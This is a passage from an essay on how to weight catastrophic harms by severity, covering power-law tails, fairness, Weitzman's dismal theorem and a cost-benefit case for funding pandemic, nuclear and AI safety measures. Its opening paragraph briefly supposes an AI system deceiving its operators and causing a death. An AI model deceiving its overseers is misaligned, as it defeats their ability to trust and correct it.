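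In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff doubted that any formula based on the number of deaths could work, because accidents also matter as signals of future trouble. A fault that kills one person at a new kind of reactor may reveal a flaw in 50 others, while a bus crash that kills 40 may reveal nothing new. The first death caused by an AI system that deceived its operators could be a similar warning. This is a strong objection to judging a past accident by its death toll alone, but it has less force when people compare future risks. Such a warning should raise the estimated probability of further deaths, and weighted harm already depends on that probability.

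### The conflict with fairness

Avoiding catastrophes can also conflict with sharing risk fairly, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is certain to live. Giving each an independent 50 per cent risk instead would be fairer to the person who was certain to die, and the expected number of deaths would still be one. But it would create a 25 per cent chance that both die, where before there was none.

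When researchers put people in this position, most choose the fairer option. In one survey, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10 per cent risk of death, or give it all to 50 of them, who would then face a 5 per cent risk while the rest faced 15 per cent. Either way, ten people would die on average. All but one respondent chose equal doses, even though this makes very high death tolls slightly more likely.

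Such choices can look like indifference to catastrophe when people are really trying not to abandon anyone. Keeney's theorem also assumes that individual risks are independent, but in a global catastrophe they usually aren't, because a single event threatens everyone at once. Spreading such a risk more equally need not make mass death more likely. The conflict with fairness is therefore a weaker objection to giving extinction extra weight than to setting steep FN lines for factories.

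### When the largest events dominate

When severities follow a power law and each death counts equally, each tenfold band of severity contributes 10^(1−α) times as much expected harm as the one below. With a weight of s^k, an event that is ten times as deadly counts 10^k times as much instead of ten times, so the factor becomes

10^(k−α)

If k is greater than α, more severe bands contribute more, and the largest events account for most of the weighted harm. If k equals α, every band contributes equally. If k is less than α, most of the weighted harm comes from small events.

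Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, proves a general rule that leads to the same result. Raising a quantity with tail exponent α to the power k produces a quantity with tail exponent α/k. For instance, if α is 1.5 and k is 2, the weighted severity has a tail exponent of 0.75, which is low enough for the largest events to dominate.

The table shows the share of weighted harm that comes from events killing more than 800 million people, assuming that deaths per event follow a power law between 1,000 and 8 billion.

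| Tail exponent α | Weight √s | Weight s | Weight s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 (wars between states) | 12% | 66% | 97% |
| 0.67 (conflicts of all kinds) | 3% | 54% | 95% |
| 1.5 (for comparison) | 0.0001% | 0.08% | 68% |

At the exponents found for war, even the linear weight, which counts each death equally, puts most of the concern on events that kill more than a tenth of humanity. So if the power law holds that far, someone who accepts that wars come in all sizes and rejects every cut point should still worry most about the very largest wars. Replacing the extinction cutoff with a smooth weight need not lower the priority of extinction-scale risks, and it may raise the priority of large wars that the cutoff excludes.

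Hanson collected exponents for deaths of about 1.4 for tornadoes and terrorist attacks, 0.41 for earthquakes, and 0.26 for whooping cough and measles. For the largest events to dominate, k would have to exceed 1.4 for tornadoes, whereas even a strongly concave weight would be enough for measles. Nobody has measured α for AI, so we can't tell which of these cases it resembles.

### The endpoint returns

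Events that kill over a tenth of humanity can account for most of the expected harm even if extinction itself adds little to it. Hanson points out that someone who cared only about the number of deaths would hardly care whether a disaster killed 99 or 99.9 per cent of people. For hazards with a low exponent, that person would worry most about disasters that kill roughly half the population.

The share of weighted harm that comes from extinction depends on how the curve ends. If k is greater than α and the curve has a hard cutoff, so that any strong enough disaster kills everyone, extinction accounts for approximately

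1 − α/k

of the total. For wars between states, this is 47 per cent with the linear weight and 74 per cent with s². With the soft cutoff, the last survivors are so hard to kill that extinction accounts for almost nothing. Under the linear weight, wars that leave fewer than 100 survivors contribute about 2.7 million expected deaths per war with the hard cutoff but only 170 with the soft one.

The largest possible death toll matters too. If the curve for wars between states stopped at 80 million deaths instead of 8 billion, the average weighted harm per war would be about nine times lower with the linear weight and about 870 times lower with s². Someone who replaces a cut point with a convex weight therefore has to know where the curve ends, but there are few or no data there. Anyone who also counts the people who would have lived if not for an extinction has to extend the scale far beyond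 8 billion.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman's *dismal theorem* showed what can happen without an upper bound when working out how much society should sacrifice now to protect itself against extreme climate change. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. If its value is proportional to 1/c², where c is consumption, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90 per cent of it, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99 per cent.

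Weitzman argued that our uncertainty about the worst outcomes should have a fat tail because we have little evidence about them. As consumption falls towards zero, its probability then shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra dollar grows. An extra dollar in the future therefore has infinite expected value, which implies that society should be willing to give up almost everything today to provide a little more in the worst futures. The same thing happens when k exceeds α and the power law has no upper limit, because the weight rises faster than the probability falls. Weitzman concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't assess fat-tailed risks.

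Critics have mainly attacked the formula for the value of a dollar, according to Rheinberger and Treich. The economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck objected that this value cannot rise without limit. Antony Millner, also an economist, proposed a framework in which catastrophes contribute less to the total loss. The critics are right that the infinity comes from the formula, and limiting how bad the worst outcome can be removes it. But the answer may then depend heavily on the limit. If consumption can't fall below 1 per cent of today's level, an extra dollar is worth at most 10,000 times as much as now, while a floor of 0.1 per cent raises the maximum to a million times. We can't use evidence about ordinary losses to choose the floor.

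### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments already use a method that weights harm linearly and avoids infinities. American agencies multiply the number of lives they expect a policy to save by the *value of a statistical life*, an amount based on what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. In 2021 the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Carl Shulman apply this method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They consider a programme that includes better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade.

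They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume the programme would lower the chance of such an event by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps.

1. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9.
2. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
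3. At $7 million a life, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion.

The programme passes the test even without counting foreigners or future generations. Under what they consider more realistic assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefits are over 20 times the cost. The cut-off of 5 billion does little harm here, because counting smaller catastrophes would only add to the benefits.

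The weakest assumption is that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption easier to understand but isn't evidence for it. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85 per cent, based on estimates by Toby Ord. The programme would break even if it reduced that risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or about a thirtieth of the total.

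The case for the pandemic measures is stronger. They make up more than nine tenths of the itemised costs, and they would mostly prevent the kinds of disaster that have happened before. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk or on extrapolating the tail of the severity distribution. The case for the AI measures depends more on judgement, but they are cheap, at up to $10 billion. On the most cautious assumptions, they would break even if they lowered the chance of a catastrophe that decade by about 1 in 65,000.

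Shulman and Thornley care about future generations, but they don't want governments to treat the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly bad. They argue that such a policy would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. They would instead add to the calculation only what citizens are willing to pay, for moral reasons, to protect future generations. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

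Shulman and Thornley also claim that this policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave extinction overriding priority. They point out that measures often overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak cuts the total risk by half a percentage point. If better detection has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same research cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

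This is convincing as long as governments still have cheap and effective measures to fund. It works less well for existential catastrophes that kill few people. A method that counts only the lives saved would give no weight to preventing a permanent dictatorship, unless citizens were willing to pay for that separately.

### Remaining difficulties

If the weight keeps rising with severity, a tiny probability of extinction can outweigh a much more likely, smaller disaster. With a linear weight, a one-in-8-million chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 1,000 people. With s², a one-in-64-trillion chance is as bad. Few people would sacrifice 1,000 lives to remove such a remote danger, particularly if the probability were only a guess. Ignoring probabilities below some level or capping the weight at a certain death toll could avoid this result, but either rule would introduce a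 new cut point.

Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. In the example with the factory, the epidemic and extinction, extinction ranks first under the linear weight, with 8,000 expected deaths. If its true probability were one in 10 million instead of one in a million, it would have 800 expected deaths and rank below the epidemic. No record could show which probability was right. A step at extinction would keep extinction first in either case, but only because it gives the epidemic no weight.

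An analyst who includes injuries, poverty or lost freedom must also decide how much each counts relative to a death, and these choices may matter more than the shape of the weight. Laws that set separate thresholds for casualties and money require a similar comparison, but only at the threshold, while a smooth weight requires one at every level of harm.

People can also manipulate weights. In the example, an agency that wanted to fund work on extinction could choose k = 0.8, while one that preferred pandemic work could choose 0.7, and both numbers would sound reasonable. Nonlinear weights also give people a reason to argue about what counts as one event. With s², an accident that kills 1,000 people has a weight of a million, but reporting it as ten accidents with 100 deaths each would lower the total to 100,000. The linear weight avoids both problems because it has no exponent to choose and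 gives the same total however anyone divides the deaths.
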